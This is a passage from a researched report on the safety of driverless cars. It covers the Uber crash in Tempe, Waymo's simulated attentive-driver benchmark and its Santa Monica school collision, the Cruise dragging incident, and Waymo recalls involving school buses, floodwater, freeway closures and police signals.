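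The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies thought the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system on and 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Volvo was testing its own system and assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

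The supervisor was the remaining safeguard. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the drive, and she looked down towards the phone for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down again 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked after it. In a test under the same lighting, a police officer driving the car could see a pedestrian at the edge of the road from 194 metres away.

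The NTSB named the supervisor's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and oversight of its supervisors. Further factors were weak state oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Although the software had more than five seconds of warning, the emphasis on the supervisor makes sense because everyone expected the experimental system to fail sometimes, and the supervisor was there to handle those failures.

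Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's tracking history when the object's classification changed, and so that it could brake hard to lessen the impact of an unavoidable collision. The company told investigators that the new version would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than 4 seconds before impact, as Fortune (2019) reported. Uber made this estimate after its engineers had studied the crash in detail.

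### Four kinds of miss

A driverless car can miss a hazard in four ways, and each needs a different fix. Its sensors may not detect the hazard, or its software may fail to recognise it, predict its movement wrongly, or assess the danger correctly but give another goal priority.

A better classifier can't identify a hazard that the sensors don't register. In June 2026 an empty Zoox car drove into a fire scene obscured by heavy smoke, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Adding another type of sensor or cleaning the lens can reduce such misses.

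The car sensed Herzberg but did not recognise her. More training examples might have helped, but a car doesn't have to know what an object is to avoid hitting it. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) recommends fail-safe braking when the software is unsure of an object's class. This approach causes more false alarms.

A driverless car can also wrongly predict what another vehicle will do, even when its sensors and classifier have both worked. In June 2022 a Cruise taxi turning left stopped in the middle of an intersection because its software predicted that an oncoming car would turn. IEEE Spectrum reports that the other car was going too fast to turn. It went straight and hit the taxi, injuring passengers in both cars.

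The one-second pause in Tempe is the clearest case of software detecting a danger but delaying its response to serve another goal. That goal, avoiding needless emergency braking, was reasonable because such braking can also hurt people. Engineers needed to change the software's priorities, since better sensors would not have shortened the pause.

### Research on unfamiliar scenes

Engineers can't list every object that might appear on a road, and neural networks do worst on scenes unlike their training examples. Researchers are trying several approaches to this problem.

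An end-to-end model is a single network that turns sensor data directly into a path for the car. It has no hand-written rule that discards a pedestrian's track when her classification changes. It may still ignore the track, and engineers will find it harder to discover why because there are no separate steps to inspect. Waymo researchers presented an end-to-end model called EMMA in 2024, built on Google's Gemini language model. They acknowledged that it could process only a few camera frames at a time, used neither lidar nor radar, and needed a lot of computing power.

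Other groups use vision-language models, which are trained on images and text together. They hope that a model trained on descriptions of overturned lorries and street parades will cope better when it encounters one. In 2025 Nvidia published Alpamayo-R1, which writes out a short chain of reasoning before it chooses a path. Its planned paths were up to 12% more accurate in difficult cases than those of a comparable model without the reasoning, and it had fewer close encounters in simulation. The gain is useful, but it can't be converted into a number of crashes avoided. The written reasons may also not be what determined the path.

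Progress on rare events is difficult to measure because ordinary driving contains so few of them. In 2025, Waymo released 4,021 recorded driving segments, chosen for situations that make up less than 0.03% of daily driving. Human raters judged several possible paths for each scene, because a car can handle an unusual situation well without copying what the recorded driver did.

Simulation can supply events that no car has recorded. In February 2026 Waymo described a model that generates artificial camera and lidar data for scenes such as a tornado on the road ahead. Engineers can repeat such a scene thousands of times without endangering anyone. But a car that has learned to handle simulated smoke may fail in real smoke if the simulator gets the scattering of light wrong. Simulation is also limited to events that engineers think of or that the software generates.

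## What do human drivers catch, and what do they miss?

Traffic crashes killed an estimated 36,640 people in the United States in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026). That is 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles driven, down from 1.19 in 2024. For the first half of 2026, NHTSA estimates 16,750 deaths and a rate of 1.02, down from 1.05 a year earlier (Potter, *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, 2026). The National Safety Council, a non-profit group, counts 18,460 deaths in the same six months, according to Land Line's *Traffic fatalities fall, but some states buck the trend* (2026). The council's totals are higher partly because it includes people who die up to a year after a crash, while NHTSA counts only deaths within 30 days.

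In 2025, one person died for every 91 million miles driven. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would need about 7,600 years to cover that distance. Drivers evidently handle almost everything they meet on the road, although seat belts, airbags and ambulances also keep many of their mistakes from killing anyone.

Potter reports that 39,254 people died in traffic crashes in 2024. Crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver killed 11,904 of them, or 30%, and crashes tied to speeding killed 11,288, or 29%. Drunk drivers often speed, so adding the two shares would count some deaths twice.

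The shares for distraction and fatigue are much less certain. NHTSA officially counted 3,275 deaths in 2023 in crashes involving a distracted driver, about 8% of the total, and 633 in crashes involving a drowsy one, under 2%. Both figures are almost certainly too low, because no test like the blood test for alcohol can show after a crash that a driver was reading a message or nodding off, and few survivors volunteer it. When NHTSA's economists tried to correct for this, they attributed about 10,500 deaths in 2019 to distraction, more than three times the official count for that year. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity, estimated in 2024 that about 18% of fatal crashes involve a drowsy driver.

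### What people read from a scene

Drivers spend a lot of their attention on what other people intend to do. A cyclist who glances over her shoulder is probably about to move out. A man standing at the kerb with his back to the road probably isn't about to cross. Gestures are harder to read because their meaning depends on who makes them. A raised palm means "stop" when it comes from a police officer and "thank you" when it comes from a driver who has just been let in. People can tell the difference without effort because they have seen such gestures all their lives.

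Drivers also infer things they can't see. Exhaust from a parked car on a cold morning suggests that it may pull out, and feet visible under a van suggest that somebody is about to walk round it. This skill comes with practice. In driving simulators, experienced drivers look more often than new drivers towards places that could hide a pedestrian. Britain has tested learners on this skill since 2002 by showing them filmed scenes and timing how soon they respond to a developing hazard.

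Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless-car safety, points out in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old drivers but much worse safety records. This is decent evidence that judgement can matter more than reflexes, though it doesn't explain the whole gap, because older drivers also tend to drink less and drive less at night.

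When a scene is new to them, people draw on knowledge from outside driving. Someone who has never seen a mattress tied to a car roof with string can guess what will happen when the car speeds up, because she knows about wind, string and mattresses. Software trained on driving learns about mattresses only from its training examples, unless its developers add a broader source of knowledge, as groups working with vision-language models are trying to do.

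People also know when to make an exception to a traffic rule. If a fallen tree blocks the lane, a driver will check for oncoming traffic and cross the solid line to get past. If an officer waves her through a red light, she goes. But she can also decide that a speed limit doesn't apply to her, and the deaths tied to speeding result partly from that same flexibility.

Even sober, attentive drivers can look in only one direction at a time, and they can look straight at something without noticing it. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to count the passes in a film of a basketball game, and about half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through it. A driver checking a junction for cars can overlook a motorcyclist in much the same way. A lidar that scans all round the car doesn't have this problem, although the car's software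 can still discard what the lidar measures.

### Reaction time depends on surprise

How quickly drivers brake depends on whether they expect to. The researcher Marc Green, reviewing studies of braking in 2000, concluded that alert drivers who expect to brake take about 0.7 seconds to get their foot on the pedal. They take about 1.25 seconds for an ordinary but unexpected signal, such as the brake lights of the car in front, and about 1.5 seconds for a real surprise.

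Those fractions of a second can determine whether a sober driver with his eyes on the road, doing 30 miles an hour, hits a woman who steps off the kerb 25 metres ahead. If he has been watching her and half expects her to cross, he travels 9.4 metres before braking and stops almost 3 metres short of her. If she surprises him, he travels 20 metres before braking, has less than 5 metres left to stop in, and hits her at about 24 miles an hour.

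How quickly drivers respond also depends on how fast a danger develops. If the car ahead slows very gently, it doesn't become a hazard at any clear moment, and drivers can take several seconds to respond. If it brakes hard, the danger is obvious almost at once. Researchers at Waymo use the term "ramp-up time" for how long the evidence of a hazard takes to become clear, and they found that drivers with their eyes on the road respond sooner when it is short.

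### Where the 94% comes from

Advocates of driverless cars have often claimed that human error causes 94% of crashes. The number comes from an NHTSA survey of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. Investigators examined many of them while the vehicles were still at the scene. For each crash, they recorded one "critical reason", the last failure in the chain of events leading to the crash. They assigned that reason to a driver in 94% of cases, to a vehicle in 2% and to the road or weather in another 2%, and couldn't determine it in the rest.

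A crash can have causes other than the last failure before it. Suppose a driver on worn tyres enters a badly marked bend in the rain, starts to slide and steers too hard the other way. The critical reason would be the steering. New tyres, a warning sign or a lower speed limit might each have prevented the crash, but the survey's headline number does not reflect these factors. An investigator using this method on the death in Tempe might well have recorded an inattentive supervisor and left out the one-second pause that Uber had programmed. When NHTSA published the figure in 2015, it cautioned that the critical reason was not meant as the cause of the crash or as an assignment of blame.

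The survey also doesn't show that automation would prevent 94% of crashes. A machine that replaces the driver makes its own errors, and the survey couldn't show how many because its investigators only looked at crashes involving human drivers. They also had no record of the times a driver noticed something odd and slowed down.

The data are also old and incomplete. The survey ended in 2007, the year Apple released the first iPhone, so it doesn't show how smartphones have affected drivers' attention. Investigators covered only crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight, which leaves out the hours when drivers are most likely to be drunk or falling asleep.

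### One third, or more?

In 2020 IIHS used the same survey to ask which crashes would disappear if machines replaced human drivers. EV Design & Manufacturing's *Automation won't prevent most crashes* describes the method. Researchers imagined a future in which every vehicle drove itself, then sorted the crashes by the kind of error that had contributed to them. Some drivers failed to perceive a hazard or misjudged what another vehicle would do. Others made a bad decision, such as driving too fast for the conditions or following too closely, or carried out a manoeuvre badly, for instance by overcorrecting. A separate category, incapacitation, covered alcohol, drugs, sleep and medical emergencies.

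The researchers assumed that driverless cars would perceive better than people and would never be incapacitated. Errors of perception were the only cause of 24% of crashes, and incapacitation accounted for another 10%, which gives the estimate of about a third. (A newsletter from IIHS (2020) the following month has 23% for the first figure.) If a driver was speeding and also failed to notice a pedestrian, the researchers didn't assume that better perception alone would have saved the pedestrian.

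The estimate in IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) applies if automated systems "drive too much like people", a condition that headlines tended to omit. In a passage quoted in The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Denounces Concept of Total Safety From Autonomous Cars* (2020), IIHS argued that to avoid the other two-thirds of crashes, engineers would have to program the cars to put safety ahead of speed and convenience. An industry group, Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, objected that companies already intended to do so. It read the study's numbers as showing that cars that also avoided bad decisions and clumsy manoeuvres would prevent about 72% of crashes.

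Both sides used the same data but disagreed about whether a company would build a car that breaks the speed limit when its passengers are in a hurry. The industry group was probably closer to the truth on this, at least for taxis whose makers answer to regulators. But both estimates assume that the machine perceives nearly everything and adds no new kinds of crash. That assumption is generous, since the Tempe car hit Elaine Herzberg even though its sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier. Determining whether real driverless cars crash less often requires their mileage records, which a classification of old human crashes can't replace.

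### Waymo's model of an attentive driver

Waymo has built a simulated driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict") as a stricter benchmark than the average driver. NIEON is never drunk or sleepy and never looks away, but it still needs time to respond, as a person would.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), a paper from the company, describes how the test works. Waymo's engineers take a conflict that another road user has started, such as a car pulling out, and run it once with Waymo's software and once with NIEON. They then compare how many collisions each has and how many of those would cause injuries. NIEON's response time comes from a straight line that Waymo's researchers fitted to data on real drivers with their eyes on the road:

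response time = *a* + *b* × ramp-up time

With made-up values of 0.4 seconds for *a* and 0.8 for *b*, NIEON responds after 0.8 seconds to a hazard that becomes obvious in half a second, and after 2 seconds to one that takes 2 seconds. Lowering *a* makes NIEON faster in every situation, roughly like choosing a quicker person from the population. Waymo can therefore adjust how demanding its own test is.

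In a 2021 study, Waymo researchers also reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened in and around Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and replaced one of the vehicles with a simulated Waymo car. When the Waymo car replaced the vehicle that had started the conflict, it avoided the crash in all 52 simulations. When it replaced the other vehicle, it avoided 32 of 39 crashes and made four less severe. In the remaining three, another vehicle hit it from behind and the outcome was the same. A 2022 follow-up tested NIEON in a set of these crashes, in place of the vehicle that had not started the conflict. NIEON prevented 62.5% of them and cut the risk of serious injury by 84%, while Waymo's software prevented 75% and cut the risk by 93%.

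The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, since a car that doesn't speed or run red lights will avoid most crashes that began with someone doing so. The NIEON comparison is more informative, but a gap of 12.5 percentage points would be only two crashes in a set of 16. The imaginary human in that comparison also did strikingly well, avoiding most of the fatal crashes simply by being sober and watching the road.

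Waymo wrote the software, built the reference driver and ran the simulations. Outsiders can read the papers, but they can't rerun the tests with the company's software. Even an honest simulation of this kind misses situations that people handle easily and a driverless car gets wrong, because the sample includes only fatal crashes that a person failed to avoid. And because NIEON enters a conflict at the speed set by the scenario, the test measures how well a driver responds to a conflict but not how well it avoids getting into one.

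### The collision in Santa Monica

Waymo used a model of this sort, presumably NIEON itself, to support its claim that an attentive driver would have hit the child in Santa Monica at about 14 miles an hour. Its own car had slowed from 17 to under 6 before hitting the child. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) calls the model peer-reviewed but doesn't show the calculation.

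The claim can be checked for consistency by calculating how much later the imagined person started braking. If the car slowed by 7 metres per second every second, it needed 3.6 metres of road to go from 17 to 6 miles an hour. Slowing from 17 to 14 at the same rate takes only 1.3 metres, so the imagined person would have started braking 2.3 metres further on, or 0.3 seconds later at 17 miles an hour. If both braked harder, at 9 metres per second every second, the delay would be just over 0.2 seconds.

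That is a believable gap between a machine and an alert human, and it may even be too small. Waymo hasn't published how long its car took to respond. If it took 0.3 seconds, the person in the model took 0.6, which is very quick for someone surprised by a child. A driver who needed 1.5 seconds would not have braked at all before hitting her. The difference between 6 and 14 miles an hour matters for the child because a car has more than five times as much energy at the higher speed.

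The Autopian's *A Self-Driving Waymo Hit A Kid* (2026) concluded that a human driver would probably have hit the child too, and that the car handled the situation as well as it could have. But both conclusions take the car's speed of 17 miles an hour as given. Koopman (2026) discusses, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, the reply that a careful driver would already have slowed down near a school. In Axios he adds that such a driver might have taken another route.

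There were plenty of warning signs nearby. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. The preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) adds that the Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school. It turned left and drove past five vehicles queued in the opposite lane. The nine-year-old child got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and the large SUV ahead. A parent who had just dropped someone off there would have had a fair idea of why those cars were queuing and who might get out of them.

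The table shows how much a lower speed would have helped. It assumes the same braking rate as before and starts from the point where the Waymo car began to brake, 3.6 metres from the child. It ignores her movement.

| Approach speed | When braking begins | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | When the Waymo car braked | Contact at 6 mph |
| 17 mph | 0.3 s later | Contact at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | When the Waymo car braked | Stops 0.4 m short |
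| 15 mph | 0.3 s later | Contact at 11 mph |
| 11 mph | 0.3 s later | Stops 0.4 m short |

So a person with ordinary reflexes who had slowed to 11 miles an hour would have done better than the machine did at 17, and a machine going 11 would have done better still. Nobody has measured how many drivers go that slowly on that street at half past eight in the morning, and anyone who uses such a careful driver as the standard has to argue for that choice.

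According to the NTSB, the Waymo collision near Grant Elementary happened in a 25-mile-an-hour school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15-mile-an-hour one. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) infers that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. That is possible, but the car could also have left the slower zone at exactly 15 and reached 17 with very gentle acceleration. Its speed log would show whether it had been speeding.

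A child struck by a Waymo robotaxi outside an elementary school didn't need an ambulance. It was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child, according to federal records cited in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* (2026).

NHTSA opened its inquiry on 28 January, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. It is examining the car's caution that morning, how Waymo's system is meant to behave around schools at drop-off and pick-up times, whether the system keeps to posted speed limits, and what the company did after the impact. The agency has asked Waymo how its cars recognise groups of children and how often they have driven through school zones. It also asked for video of the 30 seconds before the collision, which Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser to NHTSA, had urged Waymo to release. The answers are blank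 in the public copy of Waymo's reply. Reuters mentioned the inquiry on 9 November but reported no outcome, in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary account on 3 March.

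## Which situations have driverless cars got wrong that a person would have read correctly?

People can reasonably disagree about whether a careful driver would have avoided the child in Santa Monica. Most of the failures on record are clearer, because an ordinary driver would have understood the situation. Many of them appear in the recall filings that companies send to NHTSA.

### The woman under the Cruise car

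The most serious case happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A woman was crossing a street against the signal when a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi had barely begun to brake when it hit her at about 19 miles an hour. A person might well have hit her too. But after stopping, the taxi set off again to pull over, with the woman underneath it, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

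Exponent, an engineering consultancy hired by Cruise's lawyers, examined the car's data. The software had detected a collision but misclassified it as a side impact, and the car was designed to clear the lane after a side impact. The software was also no longer tracking the woman, although one camera still showed her legs. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

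Pulling over after a minor bump is usually sensible, since a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard, but the software applied that rule to a situation it had misjudged. A human driver who saw someone fall in front of the car, felt a thump and could no longer see her would know roughly where she was, even without a camera under the car.

Cruise recalled 950 cars that November and changed their software so that they would stay in place after more kinds of collision. By then California had suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because officials said Cruise had not told them about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

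### Driving past school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past while the lights were still flashing.

Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) why its cars sometimes moved off while waiting for a school bus. The cars' software is designed to keep them from blocking "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the school bus and moved the car out of the way.

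The features had existed before the release without causing this problem. An invented example shows how a new prediction method can expose a fault in an old rule. Suppose the planner assigns a penalty of 4 to driving past the bus, and a penalty to waiting of 10 times the probability that the car is in the bus's way. If that probability is 0.1, the penalty for waiting is 1 and the car waits. If a new prediction method puts the probability at 0.6, the penalty for waiting is 6 and the car goes. Waymo hasn't published the penalties its planner uses or said whether it works in quite this way.

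A person would not make this mistake, because she knows the bus has stopped to let children on or off.

The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour and then carried on past a school bus. Waymo found it through its own monitoring. It knows of 12 citations for the same behaviour between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. The company pointed out that the cars' sensors and their ability to avoid pedestrians worked normally as they passed the buses. But a child can run out from in front of a bus, where the sensors may not detect her until very late. The law requires everyone to stop so that her safety doesn't depend on a driver's reactions. The Straits Times reported that in one of the 19 violations the Austin school district documented, a Waymo car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

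### Driving into a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it only slowed down and kept going, as Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places the road in San Antonio, Texas. This was probably the same car that floodwater washed into a creek, as reported in RTTNews' *Waymo Recalls 3,800 Robotaxis Due To Flood Risk* (2026).

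Waymo described the fault as a tendency to slow but not stop for such water on faster roads, but didn't explain why it happened. Most water on a road is harmless, so the cars may miss some dangerous water because they are designed to avoid needless stops. But a driver who is unsure how deep the water is can stop gradually and turn round.

### Gates, poles and closed lanes

In other cases the car either failed to recognise an obstacle or underestimated the damage from hitting it. The 2025 recall over gates and chains followed 16 collisions between 2022 and 2024, none of which injured anyone. When NHTSA opened its inquiry into the collisions, it noted that some of the objects were clearly visible and that a competent driver would be expected to avoid them. In May 2024 a Waymo car in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole at 8 miles an hour. The car had detected the pole, but the software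 had assigned too low a "damage score" to hitting it.

Driverless cars have also failed to predict unusual movement. In December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle across two lanes. A few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. The software had predicted that the pickup would go in the direction it was facing, but a person who noticed the tow truck would have known that the pickup would follow it.

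Mistakes at closed freeway lanes have proved harder to fix. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described 13 cases of its cars entering construction zones. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into an active construction zone.

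Waymo said that in the Bay Area cases its software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway, or both. The company didn't name the other hazard. Leaving a lane to avoid slow traffic may be right if the next lane is open. A person understands that a row of cones closes the whole lane behind it, however wide the gaps are, but software that treats each cone as a separate object to avoid will find plenty of room between them.

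This could frighten passengers. In May, a Waymo taxi carrying Elliot Slade and his fiancée drove through a construction zone while police chased it. Slade told CBS News that there were signs and flashing lights, and that the car sped up (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). It eventually left the freeway and stopped in a residential area. His account fits Waymo's admission that its cars could drive through such zones "at speed", although the filing doesn't mention a police chase.

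### Police officers in the road

The California Highway Patrol sometimes slows freeway traffic with a manoeuvre called a traffic break. A patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes so nobody can pass. This leaves a stretch of empty road ahead, where crews can clear debris or a crash.

On 6 November 2026 a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past police, briefly driving onto the shoulder before they blocked its way (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes a video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to slow it down.

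Many people don't know what a traffic break is either. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan says the first one he met after moving to California confused him. But he saw police cars swerving in front of him with their lights on, so he slowed down and stayed behind them. He didn't need to know the manoeuvre's name, or that any rule covered it, to guess that the officers didn't want him to pass. Hogan thinks the Waymo car would probably have avoided hitting anyone, but he worries that workers further on may step into the road because they believe police are holding back all the traffic.

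Neither Waymo nor the California DMV has publicly explained why the car tried to pass. The car may not have recognised the patrol car as a police vehicle, or may have recognised it but treated it as a slow, erratic vehicle to overtake.

In the second police case, in May 2026, a Waymo car approached an intersection where officers were directing traffic by hand. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports, based on the recall filing, that the car recognised an officer's signal to stop and obeyed it. Passing traffic then hid the officer. Once the traffic had cleared, the car drove into the intersection, although no officer had waved it on, and collided with another vehicle. Waymo found that its software did not reliably keep following an officer's instruction while something blocked its view of the officer.

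So the car recognised the gesture but did not retain it. Uber's software failed in a similar way in Tempe, where it discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. A human driver who loses sight of an officer behind a lorry assumes that the officer is still there and the order still holds.

Waymo has linked only this one collision to the fault. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* dates the collision to 8 May and reports that the repair went out between mid-September and early November. If so, Waymo's cars had the fault for at least four months after the crash. Waymo filed the recall on 19 November.

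Platform Aeronaut reproduces a Waymo crash report that probably describes the same collision, since the month and the circumstances match. The Waymo car was moving at 8 miles an hour when the crash happened in Austin. Tow trucks removed both vehicles, and nobody reported an injury. According to the report, the Waymo car stopped, waited for cross traffic to clear and went ahead, and the other driver entered the intersection because an officer had directed them to. The report didn't mention that an officer had also signalled the Waymo car to stop, so a reader in May could have taken the crash for an ordinary misunderstanding at a busy junction.

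### The school-bus repair

Waymo sent a software fix for the school-bus problem to its whole fleet between 5 and 17 November 2025, and decided on 2 December to file a recall. The fix was meant to stop cars from treating moving out of a bus's way as more important than staying stopped for it.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a recall query, an inquiry into whether a repair worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to The Straits Times, most of the incidents NHTSA knows about happened after Waymo had finished the repair. The agency wants to find out what caused them.

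The repair may have removed the fault Waymo identified but left others in place. Waymo's engineers found that fault while investigating an increase in the rate at which cars passed school buses, which suggests that some cars were already passing them before the August software release. A car might also misjudge whether the lights are flashing, or fail to see the stop arm when another vehicle blocks it, but these are guesses, and NHTSA has not reported a cause.

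Waymo replies that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That period includes about five months of classes, even though schools were closed for much of the summer. In 2025 the company received 12 citations in about seven weeks. At that rate, it would have received more than 30 in five months, so having none is unlikely to be luck. If cities are still enforcing the law in the same way, Waymo's later changes probably helped a lot. But after the first repair, the problem continued for months while the company believed it was fixed. A car can also pass a bus without getting a citation, as the car on 22 September did.

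### The freeway repairs

Waymo has tried several times to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars enter construction zones in Phoenix |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has measures in place to improve the response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter a closed lane in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
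| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software |
| 25 June to late July | Cars return to the freeways |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more cars enter closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo changes its operating limits to reduce the risk |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes closed with cones |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 17 to 18 November | News emerges that Waymo has stopped freeway service nationwide |
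| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall |

Waymo told NHTSA that its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, but *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) did not report their return until 29 July. The earlier date may refer to driving without public passengers.

Waymo's June repair improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight against other hazards, and made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. It also improved the handling of planned closures and made more remote assistance available to cars that entered a zone anyway. Three cars still entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, notes that the incursions on 9 November came only three days after another change meant to keep cars away from closed lanes.

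The new recall covers all 4,488 cars in the fleet. Waymo says none of the 11 autumn incursions led to a collision or injury. Kelety (2026) reported that the DMV was concerned because people and machinery were working in the zones the cars entered. The agency also noted that the November incidents had followed corrective action. It has set no date for a return, according to Potter. On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a remedy, so for now the cars stay off freeways.

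Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", though its filings describe 24 incursions between April and November. About 18 of them happened on four days, when several cars with the same software met closures and made the same kind of mistake. The software may therefore have failed in far fewer than 24 distinct situations.

That clustering also makes repairs hard to judge. Waymo's cars drove on freeways for about two months without a publicly known incursion, between the reported return in late July and the first incursion in October. If the software mishandles only certain closures, those two months might just mean that no car encountered one, though they could easily have looked like success.

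On the day its car drove into floodwater, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive in bad weather and changed their maps. These measures keep cars away from places that might flood, so they help only if someone predicts the flood correctly. NHTSA noted in a letter of 11 May that a permanent remedy was still under development. Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas that month because its taxis were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News.

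### People do these things too

Human drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally. In a 2025 survey by the National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services, 114,239 bus drivers counted 67,258 illegal passes in one day. The association estimated from this that there are about 39 million in a school year. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so that is roughly one illegal pass for every 85,000 miles.

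In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars were driving at least two million miles a week without a driver. At the human rate, they would have illegally passed about 165 stopped school buses in the seven weeks when they received 12 citations. But the survey behind the human rate counts every pass that a bus driver noticed, ticketed or not, while the 12 includes only citations that Waymo linked to one fault. Taxis in city centres may also meet fewer school buses than cars in the suburbs. A fair comparison would divide illegal passes by the number of stopped buses that each group met. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses, but the company didn't include the figures in its filing.

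One could reasonably guess that Waymo's cars, even with the fault, passed school buses less often than people do. But people who pass a school bus are usually distracted or impatient, or don't know the rule, whereas the Waymo cars had often already slowed or stopped for the bus before passing it.

Of all these cases, flooding is the one people handle worst. More than half of flood drownings in the United States happen after someone drives into dangerous water, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In June 2025 a flash flood in San Antonio killed 13 people, most of them after the water swept their vehicles away. Nobody counts how many drivers reach flooded roads and turn round, so we can't compare Waymo's rate with a human one. An attentive local driver might well have stopped where the Waymo car went on, but many people would have made the same mistake.

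Human drivers also enter construction zones, often with worse results. In a 2025 survey by the Associated General Contractors of America, an industry group, 60% of highway contractors reported that a vehicle had crashed into one of their work zones in the previous year. Waymo's 11 autumn incursions caused no crashes. Nobody counts the people who drive into a closed lane, realise their mistake and leave, which would be a closer comparison.

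### Why the cases don't give a rate

The recalls show that driverless cars have made the kinds of errors that attentive people seldom make, and that some of those errors came back after a repair, but not how often this happens.

Strange events get more publicity, which makes driverless cars look worse than a complete record would. A driverless car that tries to overtake the police makes national news, while a drunk driver who does the same makes local news at most. But other events never become public, which makes the cars look better. The crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA don't cover a car that drives through a closed lane and hits nothing. Outsiders learn of such an event if a passenger films it, the police respond, or the company includes it in a recall.

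The distance driven is also missing. The fleet listed in Waymo's recalls grew 46%, from 3,067 cars in December 2025 to 4,488 in November 2026, and Waymo extended its freeway service to Miami and Austin during 2026, so more incursions might reflect more driving. Telling whether the June repair helped would require knowing how many closed lanes the cars met before and after it, and how many they handled correctly.

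Even a company with full access to its own data may be able to estimate the rate of a rare crash only within a wide range. Cruise estimated that, without its repair, a collision like the one in San Francisco, with a risk of serious injury, might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver at the time. The chance of at least one such crash by then was 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%, if the true rate was one in 10 million miles, and about 5% if it was one in 100 million. A single crash makes the higher rate more likely but can't rule out either.

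## Do driverless cars crash less often than people?

Outsiders need to know a company's mileage as well as its number of crashes to calculate its crash rate. NHTSA requires companies to report their crashes but not their mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and it is the only American operator whose driverless cars have driven far enough for a detailed comparison with human drivers.

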